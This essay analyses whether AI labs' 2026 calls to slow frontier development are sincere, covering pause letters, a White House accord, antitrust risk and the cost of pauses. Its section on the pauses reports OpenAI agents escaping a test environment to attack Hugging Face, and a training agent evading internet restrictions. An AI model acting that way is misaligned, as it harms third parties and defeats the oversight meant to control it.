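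In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Quartz quoted Anthropic's view that the world should have "the option to slow" frontier development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, a pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and to show credibly that they had done so. Any one of them could therefore prevent a pause by refusing to take part.

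In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. None of the signatories promised to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future", according to a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

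OpenAI also made an earlier promise in its 2018 charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and help it instead. This would be a major sacrifice, but OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are, and it has never announced that one qualified.

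### September's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this commitment lets others watch what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

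The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. But on 15 September Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

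Amodei and Altman both said that pacing did not mean stopping. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* summarised a longer reply in which Altman accepted that OpenAI would move more slowly than it otherwise could. Outsiders can't check a promise like that, because they don't know how fast the company would have moved otherwise.

The promise to admit evaluators is easier to judge. Amodei offered them desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. The next month METR published the worrying finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, so the evaluators have some independence.

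Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Governments have limited weapons inspections for much the same reason.

On 29 September, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signer's company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge.

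The companies promised to do this whether or not the law required it, so one company's failure does not release the others. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. An auditor may be reluctant to displease a company that chooses and pays it.

The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. So Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his mind about a slowdown. He called it "a significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduced.

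### Would it be legal to slow down together?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Felstead (2026) had raised the same problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic's call in June.

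A company may slow down on its own without breaking this law, but it risks breaking it by promising a rival to slow down if the rival does too. This is awkward for companies because a conditional promise is the natural way for rivals to escape a race that neither can risk quitting alone.

Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to hold back development. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because low bids would endanger the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. A court might treat AI companies differently from the carmakers, because they would be holding back a technology that might cause harm rather than one that would reduce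 it, but they would still be taking a legal risk.

Companies that register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit, but Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create an antitrust exemption for work on safety, perhaps modelled on the one for sharing information about cyber threats. The article argues that without an exemption, the possibility of prosecution alone may deter cautious companies from cooperating.

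In September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports their claim that the coordination began with the July letter and would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but want each company to be responsible for its own conduct. To prove an agreement, they will need more evidence than the companies' public praise for the same idea.

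Companies can also use the law as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin the work. A single company can do much of it alone, including audits, better security and longer testing, and competitors may lawfully lobby together for a law that would bind them all.

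*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a scheme that a regulator could run. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop certain work on it, and developers of similar models would then stop too until they had taken precautions. Companies that agreed among themselves to do this would run into competition law, but they could follow a legal order without an agreement.

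### What did the pauses cost?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training without waiting for their rivals. Such a pause shows concern for safety only if a less concerned company would have kept training. If a company has to pause for five weeks to repair its security, whatever it thinks about the race, only one week of a six-week pause is voluntary restraint.

OpenAI paused training after failures of its own. In July about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. On 20 September an agent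 in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models.

A company that cared only about lawsuits and angry customers might have done all this. The pauses were also partial. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, which implies that most continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. It did shelve the planned October release of an improved version that had not reliably stayed within its instructions in tests. Shelving that version probably cost OpenAI sales, though releasing an unreliable model could have cost more.

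OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure and did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards. It proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, with developers proving at each threshold that their safeguards were good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces part of the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

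To support a common measure of progress, OpenAI began publishing its models' perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This gives rivals useful information, so OpenAI gives up some advantage by publishing it. But perplexity scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same test text and nobody has trained on it, and someone would have to check both.

Anthropic's delay is the better candidate for a costly signal. On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic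 would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

The delay still benefited Anthropic, which found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and had strong commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its models. Smaller experiments continued and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, which is harder to explain as a show for outsiders.

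Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the delay had happened, since nobody else had seen the original date. It also lists what went ahead on schedule: the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the release of two more models on 9 November, and Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November. Anthropic's share price rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the shares that day.

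The same post mentions evidence in Anthropic's favour. In a filing on 26 October, the company had told investors that it had put off training a new model "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could make it lose ground to competitors. A false statement in such a filing can lead to lawsuits, so the delay was probably real. But the filing does not show how much of that time Anthropic would have needed for repairs anyway.

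Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic's current model doubles the speed of its research and a new one would raise it to 2.2 times the unaided speed, waiting 14 days loses 2.8 days' worth of unaided research. The new model could make that up in little more than a day, or in about eight days after a 90-day wait. If the new model tripled the speed of research, catching up would take about 5 days after the 14-day wait and 30 days after the 90-day wait. The voluntary rule slows Anthropic little unless its models are improving very quickly, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

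### Protecting a lead, or afraid to stop alone?

Smaller companies suspect that the leaders want to preserve their position. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at a lab backed by the United Arab Emirates, who estimates that the lab's model is about six months behind the best. He says whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market during a freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, thinks a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power and money.

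The timing adds to this suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it called for restraint, and that calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had said that free Chinese models could undermine the leading laboratories' business, and this threat gives them a commercial reason to want limits.

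Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on who has to slow down. As with countries, a pause by everyone would leave Bellamy's laboratory six months behind, while a pause by the leaders alone would let it catch up. Amodei's waiting period would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it would help the followers a little. Audits and risk reports cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they would favour the leaders if small companies had to produce them too.

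There is also good evidence that a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Signatories of the July letter complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so at least one rival did not slow down while Anthropic put off its training run. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and six weeks would be half the lead if the leaders are three months apart.

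An example shows why both explanations fit what the companies have done. Suppose company A is considering a six-month pause, and its payoff is zero if neither A nor its rival, B, pauses. A may be either a worried company that fears a disaster or an opportunist that wants to stay ahead.

| | Worried A | Opportunist A |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | +10 | +5 |
| Only B pauses | +4 | +12 |
| Only A pauses | −8 | −15 |

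Both kinds of company prefer a joint pause to an unrestrained race, but neither will pause alone, so both will call for joint restraint and keep building. Even the worried A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 57 per cent likely to pause too.

If B does stop, the worried A stops too, while the opportunist secretly keeps building. Deterring the opportunist requires an expected penalty of more than 7. If evaluators would catch it half the time, the actual penalty has to be more than 14. The White House accord has no penalty.

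A formal model of AI races supports the emphasis on penalties. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues let competitors choose whether to sign a binding promise to develop AI safely. These promises worked well in the model when other companies or an institution punished those who broke them. So far, no such punishment backs the companies' public statements.

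### Evidence that could settle it

An offer of a joint pause with strict checks would expose a company that planned to cheat, but not one that merely wanted to preserve its lead, since that company would also benefit from an honest pause. A better test is whether a company supports rules that would hurt it more than its rivals, such as limits that apply only to the most advanced models.

Anthropic does fairly well on this test. Besides the waiting period, Amodei opposes weakening AI companies' legal liability for harm and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but doubts that the audits and risk reports Amodei proposes would be hard to evade. A company's lobbying records would show whether it argues for the same rules in private. It would also be revealing if a company that had fallen behind still called for limits that would keep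 it behind.

The most useful evidence is inside the companies. Planning documents could show when Anthropic had really intended to start training and how long its engineers expected the security work to take. Embedded evaluators could confirm such dates now if the companies let them. Historians usually wait decades for such records, but the subscribers' lawsuit could produce some much sooner. If the case goes ahead, a court can order the companies to hand over internal messages.
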